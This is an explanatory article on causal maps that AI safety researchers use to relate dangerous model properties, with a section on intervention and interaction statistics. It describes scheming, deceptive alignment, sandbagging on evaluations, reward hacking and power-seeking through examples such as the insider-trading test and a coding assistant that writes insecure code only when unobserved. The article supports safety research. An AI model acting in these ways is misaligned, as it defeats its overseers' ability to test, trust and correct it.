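# Causal maps of dangerous AI capabilities and propensities

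## What is a causal map of dangerous AI capabilities and propensities?

A causal map of dangerous AI capabilities and propensities is a diagram of how an AI model's properties affect one another and how together they could lead to harm. Its nodes are the model's abilities and tendencies, features of its surroundings, and outcomes. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second. AI safety researchers draw such maps because they usually test a model for one dangerous property at a time, while most of the accidents they worry about would need several at once.

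A small example has five nodes. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. Power-seeking is a tendency to try to gain access or influence that nobody has granted. Arrows run from both of these to strategic deception, which means causing false beliefs in others to reach a goal. A model that seeks power has something to hide, and a model with situational awareness can work out who is checking on it. Another arrow runs from strategic deception to a harmful outcome, such as the model copying a company's confidential files to an outside server. The fifth node, access to tools such as a command line and an internet connection, has its own arrow to that outcome.

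If this map is right, cutting the internet connection prevents the theft but not the deception, whereas training away the power-seeking should reduce both. Someone with only a deception test score could not predict that the two remedies would have different effects. The map is an illustration, and how much evidence supports arrows like these is a separate question.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

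In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues set out much of the basic vocabulary in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. To work out what an auditor should inspect before an AI system does damage, they started from the system's effects on the world and worked backwards. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which comes from what the system can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings let it do.

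A *capability* is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. This is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call an absolute capability, a behaviour the system could show given any tools and opportunities. They distinguish it from a contextual capability, which the system can exercise now with what it has, and a reachable capability, which it could exercise after obtaining more. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could find a calculator, so the addition was a reachable capability.

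An *affordance* is a tool, access right or opportunity that a model's environment gives it. Connecting a model to the internet increases its contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones. A system can therefore become more dangerous without further training, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review every proposal to widen a system's affordances. They also point out that a system's capabilities can increase its affordances. For example, a sufficiently capable system with only a text terminal might persuade its testers to give it more access.

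A *propensity* is something a model can do and tends to do under given conditions. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, usually responded to requests for harmful or discriminatory material with a polite refusal. Users still obtained the material by "jailbreaking" the model, which means finding prompts that get around its safety training. The model therefore had the capability to produce such material but, in ordinary use, a propensity to refuse.

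That case shows why a map needs all three kinds of node. An evaluator would have called GPT-3.5 dangerous after measuring only its capability, but safe after measuring only its default behaviour. Neither measurement would have been enough to predict what would happen after public release, because that also depended on who could use the model, which prompts they could give it, and whether its output was only displayed or passed to a tool that could act on it. If a model like this had an email account, a jailbreak that once produced a nasty paragraph could make it send a thousand messages.

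The borders between the three depend partly on what the map-maker chooses to count as part of the system. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a model behind safety filters to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are a different object with different properties. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues treat a hacking manual that a developer places in front of every conversation as part of the system, so that it changes the system's capabilities, but they count an internet connection as an affordance. Either choice is acceptable if the map-maker says where the system ends.

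### The dangerous properties

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI safety evaluation methods, divides situational awareness into knowledge of oneself, inference about one's present situation, and action based on both. One test item in the review tells the reader to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. To pass, a model must work out which instruction applies to it. *Evaluation awareness*, one part of situational awareness, is recognising that one is being tested.

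*Power-seeking* is a tendency to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what the task and the model's principals (the people it acts for) allow. The definition includes that limit because legitimate work often takes resources too. The idea can also be stated mathematically, without assuming a human-like craving for power. When two situations offer the same reward, an optimal strategy tends to lead to the one that keeps more actions open. Grey and Segerie caution that this result covers only optimal strategies, and that it is unclear whether it carries over to the systems that training produces.

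Strategic deception creates a false belief to serve a goal, whereas a model that says something untrue because it has learned something untrue is making an error. *Scheming* is the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. Grey and Segerie use the word more narrowly, for a model that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Their list of what this would require is a small causal map in prose: the ability and inclination to deceive, enough situational awareness to tell training from deployment, and a tendency to plan for consequences after training ends.

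*Reward hacking* is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the task. It can make measurements of other properties unreliable. Grey and Segerie mention a run in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated on a research-engineering test, so the evaluators couldn't tell from that run whether the agent could have done the work.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Published definitions vary in strictness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, require that regaining control be very difficult or impossible. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, require only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer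 the system's behaviour, although they confine their study to systems that seek power. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) has a definition close to the one used here, but adds that deception, power-seeking or plain misalignment may cause the loss. A causal map works better with a definition that leaves out causes. If deception is part of what "loss of control" means, an arrow from deception to loss of control is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

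### What the two kinds of evaluation measure

A capability evaluation estimates the most a model can do. Evaluators improve the prompts, add tools, perhaps train the model further on the task, and take the best result as their estimate. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. Grey and Segerie say that every option should be within the model's abilities, that different options should reflect different tendencies, and that the wording should favour none of them. The evaluator then changes the surface details and checks whether the choice stays the same.

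Propensities are probably harder to establish than capabilities. A single success in any setting shows that a model has a dangerous capability. Sharkey and colleagues argue that establishing a propensity requires knowing how the model behaves in all settings, or at least in a representative sample of them, and the space of settings is very large. A failed capability test, however, is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because evaluators may not have found the right prompt.

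Voudouris and colleagues write both capabilities and propensities as a probability, p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour of interest, π stands for features of the situation and θ for properties of the system. To measure a capability, the evaluator holds the system fixed and varies the demands of the task. For arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and the measurement is the curve showing how success falls as these demands rise. To measure a propensity, the evaluator varies the incentives. In their example, honesty under pressure, these are how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the user's need appears and whether there are signs of monitoring. The behaviour they propose to count is giving disallowed advice, which seems closer to obedience than to honesty. These are toy examples and they ran no experiment, but the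 definition suits a causal map well because it describes how behaviour would change if the task demands or incentives were different.

Current practice mostly falls short of it. A benchmark gives an average over whatever questions its makers collected, while red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, gives the worst case the testers found. Voudouris and colleagues ask what to conclude when a system does poorly on a test of social ability but a red team gets it to scheme in a contrived situation. There is no obvious way to combine the two results, which also makes it hard to draw an arrow between social ability and scheming.

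Even a single experiment can be hard to classify as evidence of a capability or a propensity. Apollo Research placed GPT-4 in the role of a trading agent at a struggling company and gave it an insider tip about a merger. The model traded on the tip, then used public information to justify the trade to its managers. Grey and Segerie cite this test in their chapter on deception as a capability, saying it measures whether a model *can* mislead, and cite it again as evidence of a deceptive tendency. Both readings have some merit, because the model was able to deceive and did so without being told to. But how often it did so varied with the pressure it was under and the risk involved, so a figure for the tendency means little without a description of the conditions.

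Some propensity scores also depend heavily on capability, and truthfulness is the standard example. To give true answers, a model must know the truth and report it, whereas honesty requires only the reporting. Grey and Segerie imagine a model whose internal states point firmly to Lyon as the capital of France. It would be honest but wrong if it answered "Lyon", and deceptive but correct if it answered "Paris" because that answer had earned rewards. The deceptive model would score higher on a truthfulness test.

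So a rising truthfulness score may only mean that the model is better informed. The review warns that companies can exploit this by presenting a larger model's score as progress on safety. Honesty is less affected by this problem, but it is harder to test because the evaluator has to find out what the model internally represents before judging whether its answer matches. The review partly shares this confusion. It lists truthfulness among the propensities, but describes TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, as mainly a test of the capability for deception. A model that repeats the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack may just have absorbed the myth, without deceiving anyone.

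### Why test combinations

The habit of listing dangerous properties one by one goes back at least to Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, whose authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They named nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
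- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness
- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to escape from its environment and keep copies of itself running

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that the riskiest scenarios would combine several of the capabilities on the list, and called for research into which combinations are most dangerous. They also noted that a model need not have every capability itself, since a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply what is missing.

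Two years later, Grey and Segerie open their review with the same point. They argue that situational awareness and deception each look manageable in isolation, but a model with both might recognise a safety test, hide what it can do, and behave differently after release. Long-horizon planning makes this worse because the model could keep up the pretence for longer. They mostly reason about what such a model could do and do not measure how much each property adds to the other. Their argument for looking at combinations is still convincing, because testing for either property alone would not reveal the danger they describe.

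Evaluators cannot feasibly test every combination of capabilities. Nine capabilities form 502 combinations of two or more, including 36 pairs and 84 triples, and varying the tools or incentives adds more tests. Properly assessing a model on a single benchmark can take more than 100,000 queries, according to Grey and Segerie. A causal map helps evaluators choose which combinations to test. If there is good reason to think that one property matters only when another is present, or that two properties do not affect each other, they can skip most of the 502 and focus on the rest.

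Most research has not yet taken this step. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues wrote that studies of warning signs largely measure isolated failure modes, leaving it unclear how to combine them. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies covering eight properties, and they list as a limitation that they assessed each property individually and did not model how the properties contribute jointly.

"Causal map" is a loose name for several kinds of diagram. The framework of Sharkey and colleagues is a chain that runs from institutions and training decisions to effects on the world, with capabilities and propensities in a single step. The breakdown of scheming by Grey and Segerie deals almost entirely with what happens inside the model. Apollo Research published a "threat map" in June 2026 that follows pathways from the use of AI in AI research to loss of control. Systems engineers start from the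 ways supervision can fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) condenses about 250 such scenarios into roughly 30 types, including one in which a controller observes a system accurately but doesn't count the harm in question as a threat. These maps have no standard form, and a box marked "deception" may refer to the skill in one map and the habit in another.

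## What does an arrow on the map mean?

An arrow from X to Y means that setting X to a different value would change the probability of Y. Philosophers call this the interventionist reading, because it defines a cause by what would happen if something intervened on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a notation for it in the 1990s. Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, distinguishes two expressions that ordinary probability theory runs together:

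- P(Y = y | X = x)
- P(Y = y | do(X = x))

For two nodes X and Y, P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that Y has the value y given that someone has observed X to be x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y has the value y given that someone has set X to x from outside. Let X be 1 if a model has noticed that it is being tested and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if it deceives its user and 0 if not. If the map has no other nodes, an arrow from X to Y means that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) differs from P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).

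In Pearl's example, a falling barometer reading signals that a storm is more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather, because air pressure affects both the reading and the storm. Air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even though neither affects the other. General capability might be a confounder for a model's scores on awareness and deception.

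Pearl calculates the effect of an intervention by treating each node as a function of the nodes with arrows into it and random chance. Setting a node to a value replaces its function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. On the diagram, this removes the arrows into the node and keeps the arrows out of it, so the intervention can affect only the nodes downstream. In the earlier example of file theft, setting deception to zero would reduce the thefts but leave the model as power-seeking as before.

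Real interventions are rarely so clean. Suppose a researcher adds the sentence "This is an evaluation" to a prompt to find out whether noticing a test reduces deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for a proper intervention, and this one could easily fail two of them. The added sentence should fully determine whether the model notices the test, but some models will notice without it and others may disbelieve it. It should also affect deception only through noticing, but it may also remind the model to behave well. (The encyclopedia's example of this second problem is the placebo effect, in which being given a drug helps the patient although the drug does nothing.) The other two conditions are easier to meet, because the researcher can randomly choose which runs get the sentence and keep the task, tools and goal the same.

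An intervention can be informative even if it only influences a node without fully controlling it. The encyclopedia describes "soft" interventions, such as giving randomly chosen people extra income on top of what they already earn. Most prompt changes are probably soft, since the model still picks up other clues about its situation.

### Three relations that diagrams draw alike

An arrow from "models other people's beliefs" to "strategic deception" records part of the definition of strategic deception, because a model cannot deceive strategically without some representation of what others believe. A map-maker establishes this arrow by reading the definitions and the test questions. Overlapping definitions can produce correlations that look like causal evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that if A, B and C are unrelated quantities, A + B will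 still correlate with B + C. Two benchmarks that both contain questions about other people's beliefs would correlate for the same reason. Making a model better at tracking beliefs might also cause it to deceive more often or more successfully. Testing that requires separate measures of belief tracking and deception.

A cause during training changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so its effects last. For example, rewarding a model for exploiting badly written tests might make it more willing to lie in unrelated tasks. To check this, researchers would start from identical copies of one model, train some on data that reward the exploit and others on matched data that do not, then give them all the same tests for lying. They would need several training runs of each kind, because runs also differ by chance. Comparing finished models from two companies would be much weaker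 evidence, since the models would differ in many other ways.

During a single run, the model's weights stay fixed, and a cause is something that happens earlier in that run, such as the model noticing that it is being tested. The right experiment for this kind of cause is to run one model on one task many times, add a clue that it is a test to a random half of the runs, and compare what the model does next in the two halves.

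Transcripts can suggest a link of this sort without establishing it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, during a biology test. The model had read that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics, and submitted correct ones. Noticing the test may have changed its behaviour, but nobody can tell from one transcript whether the model would have dropped the plan anyway.

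The distinction also affects the remedy. If a tendency spreads during training, developers should change the training data. If a clue sets it off during a run, evaluators may only need a more realistic test.

### Necessary, sufficient, contributing and hindering links

For nodes that are either present (1) or absent (0), the main types of link have short definitions:

- X is *necessary* for Y if Y never happens without it: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.
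- X is *sufficient* for Y if Y always happens with it: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1.
- X *contributes* to Y if setting X to 1 raises the probability of Y, at least in some circumstances.
- X *hinders* Y if setting X to 1 lowers that probability, at least in some circumstances.

Epidemiologists have long worked with causes that are necessary but not sufficient. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the tuberculosis bacterium as an example. Nobody gets tuberculosis without it, but infection leads to active disease only in combination with other factors, which may include overcrowding or alcohol. Strict necessity is hard to show by experiment. If a model that lacks situational awareness never schemes in 300 runs, its true rate of scheming could still be as high as about 1%.

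Causes can combine by AND, where the outcome needs all of them, or by OR, where any one is enough. In the encyclopedia's model of a gas grill, the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter, which is 1 if someone has pressed it and 0 if not. This is an AND, because there is no flame if either is zero. The arrows from gas and igniter to flame would look the same if either were enough, so a map-maker has to write the rule beside them.

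When causes combine with an AND, dividing the blame among them makes little sense. *The causal pie model* borrows an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. The light goes out if any one is missing, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. If a scheming incident needed both awareness and motive, calling it "60% awareness and 40% motive" would make just as little sense.

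Kovařík and colleagues describe scheming as roughly an AND of three prerequisites: misalignment (having undesirable objectives), strategic reasoning and situational awareness. Part of this is true by definition, since covert pursuit of a conflicting goal requires a conflicting goal. If the outcome on the map is instead "behaves well in tests and badly afterwards", there are other routes to it. They cite an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to remove fast replicators by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes. They had no strategic reasoning, so strategic reasoning isn't necessary for beating a test. A good map would show scheming and this kind of evolution as alternative routes, joined by an OR.

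### One node can help and hinder

Situational awareness can make harm more likely and harder to detect. Kovařík and colleagues describe a simple mathematical model in which a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it never catches the assistant deliberately writing insecure code, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The assistant is misaligned and gains only from insecure code in real use. If it cannot tell tests from real use, its best strategy is to write insecure code in about one of every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, after which it will write about 10 insecure programs. If it can always tell the difference, it is certain to pass and can write 10,000 insecure programs. The calculation assumes an idealised schemer, but it shows why the map needs separate nodes for "harm in use" and "caught in testing".

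The same factor can also help and hinder a single outcome. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes five ways of getting a disease, one of which requires exposure to a factor and another of which requires its absence. Awareness could work like this. A model with a hidden goal might use its awareness to pick a safe moment to attack a server. A model with no hidden goal might attack a live server because it wrongly believed it was in a training exercise.

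Opposite effects can cancel. Suppose that better planning makes a model's lies easier to sustain, which adds 5 percentage points to its rate of deception in tests, but also helps it recognise tests and behave, which takes 5 points off. An experiment that varied only planning would find no effect, although both routes are real. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, gives the quantity a researcher should measure instead:

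E(Y | do(X = 1, M = m)) − E(Y | do(X = 0, M = m))

E is the average, X is planning, Y is deception, and M is test recognition. The researcher holds M at the same value m in both conditions, and could do this by telling every model, whether it plans well or badly, that it is in a test.

On a map with many nodes, an arrow from X to Y means that there is at least one way to fix all the other nodes so that changing X still changes Y.

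### A worked example of an interaction

The rates below are invented. They give the share of runs in which a model takes a harmful action, depending on whether it knows how its overseers check on it (awareness) and whether it has a goal that conflicts with theirs (motive).

| | No motive | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| **No awareness** | 1% | 3% |
| **Awareness** | 2% | 20% |

Awareness alone adds 1 percentage point to the base rate of 1%, and motive alone adds 2. If the two effects simply added up, a model with both would act harmfully in 4% of runs. The actual rate is 20%, so the interaction is 16 points:

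20 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 16

The final 1 adds the base rate back once, because subtracting both single-property rates removes it twice. The formula is the standard measure of interaction on an additive scale, as VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction*.

Testing each property separately would miss this interaction. A team that gives a model only information about its overseers would see the rate rise from 1% to 2%, and a team that gives it only a conflicting goal would see a rise from 1% to 3%. Both could reasonably report a small effect, because neither has tested a model with both properties (the bottom right cell).

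The remedy is a factorial experiment, which assigns runs at random to all four cells. Medical researchers have used this design for a long time, though mostly as an efficient way to test two treatments in one trial. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, cite a review of 44 such trials in which only 18% were mainly meant to study interactions. They warn that the usual analysis, which averages each treatment's effect over the other treatment, can mislead when the two interact. In the invented example, averaging gives motive an effect of 10 points, but its effect is 2 points without awareness and 18 with it.

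Small interactions take many more runs to detect than large ones. By a standard calculation, around 70 runs per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting the 16-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. If the bottom right cell were 5%, the interaction would be 1 point, and the same chance of detecting it would require more than 8,000 runs per cell.

Whether two causes interact also depends on the scale. In the lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. On the additive scale the interaction is strongly positive, at about 3 points. On the multiplicative scale it is negative, because the two exposures together multiplied the risk by 41, which is less than the product of their separate effects, about 53. If both causes have any effect, they must interact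 on at least one of these scales, so the claim that awareness and motive interact means very little without a stated scale.

The additive scale is the better guide for deciding where to put a safeguard, because it measures the number of incidents prevented. Removing asbestos would prevent more cancers among smokers than among nonsmokers, although asbestos multiplies the risk by more among nonsmokers. In the invented AI example, removing the motive would prevent 1,800 harmful actions per 10,000 runs of an aware model but 200 per 10,000 runs of an unaware one.

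### Feedback loops

Some of the relations on these maps form loops. For example, a model with more access may gain influence over the people who grant access, and so get even more. The usual kind of causal diagram does not allow loops, meaning that no path of arrows may lead from a node back to itself.

The standard way to handle a loop is to give each node a date. Access on Monday affects influence on Tuesday, which affects access on Wednesday, and no arrow points backwards in time. For a loop that runs through training, the steps would be training rounds. Deception in one round gets a good grade, which makes the model more deceptive in the next.

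A map-maker who dates the nodes has to ask how strong the loop is, which a circle of arrows doesn't show. If each new permission leads on average to half of another, one permission leads to a total of two, including itself (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.2 others, the total keeps growing until something stops it.

Dates also help determine which way arrows point. Suppose awareness, planning and deception all correlate, but awareness and deception are unrelated among models with equal planning scores. Awareness may lead to planning and then to deception, the chain may run the other way, or planning may cause both. Observational data cannot distinguish these three maps, but knowing which property came first can rule some of them out. Adding dates makes the map larger, because each property needs a node at every time step, so five properties over ten steps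 need fifty nodes.

### Why vague nodes make an arrow untestable

An arrow from "deception" to "loss of control" does not specify what anyone should change. To reduce deception, a researcher could train the model to report its own actions accurately, make it worse at tracking what people believe, remove the goal that deception would serve, or tell it that someone is watching. The last might only postpone the deception until the model thinks nobody is watching. These interventions could affect loss of control differently, so a defender of the arrow could dismiss any experimental result by saying that the experiment had changed the wrong thing.

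Other fields have the same problem. According to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulability, some epidemiologists consider a causal claim unclear when people could manipulate the cause in several ways with different results. "Losing weight lengthens life" is an example, since exercise and illness both reduce weight. Pearl says that variables such as "life style" or "attitude" may be too hypothetical to put numbers on.

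A testable node specifies the behaviour, the conditions and the measure. "Deception" might become "the share of runs in which the model gives its overseer a false account of its own actions, when a true account would make it fail the task". A researcher can change that rate in a stated way and see what else changes. But an arrow between two nodes this narrow covers only a small part of what people fear about deceptive AI. Covering the rest takes many more arrows, and some of them may point in different directions.

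## Which maps have been drawn, and where do they disagree?

Researchers have drawn at least half a dozen maps of how an AI system might come to deceive people or escape their control. The evidence for the causal links in these maps is mostly argument and experiments that other people ran for other purposes. Some differences between the maps are only in wording, but a few are disagreements about what causes what.

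### From training to power-seeking

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, drew a diagram that begins with training and ends with a model seeking power. They assume that a developer trains a large model on a lot of data and then refines it with human feedback, where people rate its outputs and training reinforces whatever they rate highly.

The map starts from two nodes, reward misspecification and situational awareness. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what earns reward and what the designers want. In one cited experiment, a system meant to grab a ball with a claw learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people rating it. Arrows from both nodes lead to a careful kind of reward hacking, in which the model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits a flaw only when it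 expects nobody to notice.

The next node is misaligned goals. Ngo and colleagues describe three routes to it and think any one of them could be enough, so this part of the map is an OR:

- Rewards may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. If raters often reward false answers that they believe, a model may learn to aim at convincing people.
- A model may come to care about the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number its supervisor records. Reward hacking could encourage this.
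- An unwanted aim may happen to go along with reward. Many tasks require resources, so training may reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself.

The last arrow leads from the resulting goals to power-seeking if those goals are broad, meaning that they cover long periods or many kinds of task. Money, influence and continued operation help with almost any such goal. Ngo and colleagues cite work that extends the first section's mathematical result from optimal strategies to some suboptimal ones.

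The argument also contains a loop. Suppose training rewards one action while the model's own goal favours another. A model that plans only one step ahead takes the action its goal favours, and training changes it until it takes the rewarded one. A model that plans further ahead, and understands that it is in training, takes the rewarded action throughout. The reward reinforces the goal that produced this behaviour, so the goal survives until the model sees a chance to act on it. This is called deceptive alignment. The same bad goal could therefore be harder to train out of a model that plans further ahead.

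The effect of better planning depends on the model's goal. A model that predicts the results of its actions more accurately will make fewer mistakes if its goal is right, but it will also pursue a wrong goal more competently.

According to the diagram's caption, arrows indicate "contributing factors", which is a weaker claim than saying that one thing is necessary or sufficient for another. Ngo and colleagues call their reasoning pre-formal and admit that many of their concepts are abstract. A March 2025 revision added newer experiments, including some in which models misled their overseers to protect their goals. These experiments mostly bear on one or two arrows each, so they make parts of the chain more believable but don't test all of it.

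Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked backward from the outcome, asking what would have to be true for AI systems to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also have "strategic awareness", meaning that the world model they use for planning includes what they would gain from more computing power or from not being switched off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A chatbot that could explain the uses of power but never used that knowledge to make plans would also lack strategic awareness.

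Carlsmith then arranges six premises in a chain and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Such systems become feasible (65%), people have strong incentives to build them (80%), and safe versions prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%). Some of the unsafe ones then do enormous damage by seeking power (65%). Multiplying these gives about 13.5%:

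0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

The last two premises are that the problem grows until nearly everyone has lost power and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Including them lowers the overall probability to roughly 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. These are personal estimates, and he warns that they are unstable and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. He also notes that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

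The argument's central causal claim is that a planning, strategically aware system with flawed objectives will usually seek power, because power is useful. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. In his example, a system running an electrical grid wrongly sends electricity only to town A. This behaviour is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it isn't power-seeking unless the system also does something like hack into extra computers or resist repair. Whether a system seeks power also depends on how easily it can gain it, just as far more people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque than would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company.

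### What a model needs in order to deceive

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of research on deception, maps a single outcome in more detail. Its map is adapted from theories of why employees commit fraud. According to the survey, deception happens only when an incentive, a capability and a trigger are all present (a logical AND), and each of the three has parts.

Incentives come from training. A model may imitate deceptive text, learn that deception earns reward, or acquire a goal that deception serves. Triggers come from the situation in which people use the model, and include gaps in supervision, inputs unlike those in training, and pressure such as a demanding user or a threat of shutdown. Any one kind of trigger can be enough.

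The capabilities fall into three groups:

- *Perception* covers self-knowledge, a model of how the world works, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and situational awareness.
- *Planning* covers long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness, which is the ability to stick to an objective.
- *Performing* covers persuasion and tool use.

Chen and colleagues call perception, planning and performing essential preconditions for deception, but in the caption of their diagram they say only that the nine abilities "correlate with deception". The weaker wording is easier to defend because they define deception broadly. Under their definition, a system deceives if its signal leads someone to act on a belief that conflicts with the system's own and the system benefits or could benefit, even if it doesn't intend to mislead. This includes sycophancy, which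 means telling users what they want to hear. They say a sycophantic model has to infer what the user wants and adapt its answer. Neither step requires long-term planning or tools, so some of the nine abilities are necessary for elaborate deception but not for deception in general.

They also claim that a capable system with an incentive will "inevitably" deceive when something triggers it, which makes the three factors sufficient as well as necessary. This claim is hard to test without measuring each factor separately. If a capable model under pressure stays honest, a defender of the map can always say that its incentive was too weak.

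If deception strictly required all three factors (incentives, capabilities and triggers), completely removing any one of them would prevent it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers must deal with all three, since fixing the incentives leaves the capabilities and triggers in place. Their advice makes sense if no single fix works completely, which is probably true. For example, if three independent fixes each halved the chance that their factor was present, one fix would halve the rate of deception and all three would cut it to an eighth.

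This map is based on a wide reading of published experiments, most of which concern one ability or one kind of pressure. Its rule for combining these factors comes from the analogy with fraud. The rule is a reasonable guess, but studies that varied one factor at a time cannot show how the factors combine.

### Lists and pathways for loss of control

Maps of loss of control have to cover more steps, and several are closer to lists. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, names seven relevant capabilities: acting and planning autonomously, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, evading oversight, persuasion, and replicating and adapting without help. It describes the list as incomplete and says experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities, or what level of each, loss of control would require.

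The report doesn't draw arrows among the seven, but its text pairs some of them, such as situational awareness and deception. Grey and Segerie also warn about that combination. Some items also overlap. Deceiving a monitor is one way of evading oversight, so an arrow between deception and evading oversight would be partly true by definition.

Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that provides the opportunity. They divide the environment into the importance of the systems the AI deals with, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it has permission to take. An AI that manages part of a power grid and can change settings without approval is high on all three, even if its underlying model is ordinary.

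The website AI Risk Explorer (AIRE) published another list in 2025, which Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, use as background for a test of power-seeking in AI system administrators. It has five capabilities and five propensities:

| Capabilities | Propensities |
|---|---|
| Agency | Power-seeking |
| Deception | Specification gaming (reward hacking) |
| Situational awareness | Deceptive alignment |
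| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Multi-agent dynamics |
| AI research and development | Lawlessness |

Separating capabilities from propensities improves on a single list, but Azarm and colleagues don't say in their summary which of the 25 pairings would be dangerous. Two of the entries would also cause problems on a map. Multi-agent dynamics describes a group of systems, so it seems to belong with the surroundings. Deceptive alignment, as Ngo and colleagues describe it, requires deception and situational awareness, so an experiment could not vary it independently of them.

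Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers a narrower case in more detail. It applies when a company uses an AI system to do AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is misaligned and inclined to scheme. These three starting conditions correspond closely to the environment, capability and propensity in the *International AI Safety Report*. The central worry is that the system passes its misalignment on to the models it helps to build, creating a feedback loop in which each step is a new generation of AI.

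Apollo Research assembled the map's pathways from published scenarios and its own expertise. It included only those in which the AI takes the harmful actions without human help, and it did not assume that the AI would carry out every step perfectly or escape detection. The map starts with a scheming system, so it doesn't cover how scheming arises or how likely it is.

Attaching Ngo and colleagues' diagram to the front of Apollo's map would not quite fill that gap. The diagram ends in power-seeking, whereas Apollo's map begins with scheming, which is covert by definition. A system that openly asked for more and more access would be seeking power without scheming. Joining the two maps would therefore require an extra arrow from power-seeking to concealment, and evidence for it.

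Risk analysts use a simpler form of map for many kinds of threat. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives each of six risks a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart for an example scenario. For biological and chemical weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass casualties. The motive belongs to a human attacker, so the map needs no propensity node for the model, except perhaps for its tendency to refuse. Chin admits that choosing what to call the hazard is partly subjective. The arrows in these flowcharts show the steps in a plausible scenario but not how often those steps would happen.

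*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on safety engineering and sorts causes by part of a control loop, such as how a controller chooses actions or its model of the process it controls. This makes it easier to include human and organisational failures, which most of the other maps leave out or reduce to a single box.

### Checking every combination

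All these maps depend on someone's judgement about which combinations to include. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a participant in the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, proposes checking every possible combination instead. Analysts would take a list of cognitive capabilities, usually 15 to 50 depending on the classification, and ask which risks each combination might enable, assuming the system also had whatever knowledge and physical means it needed.

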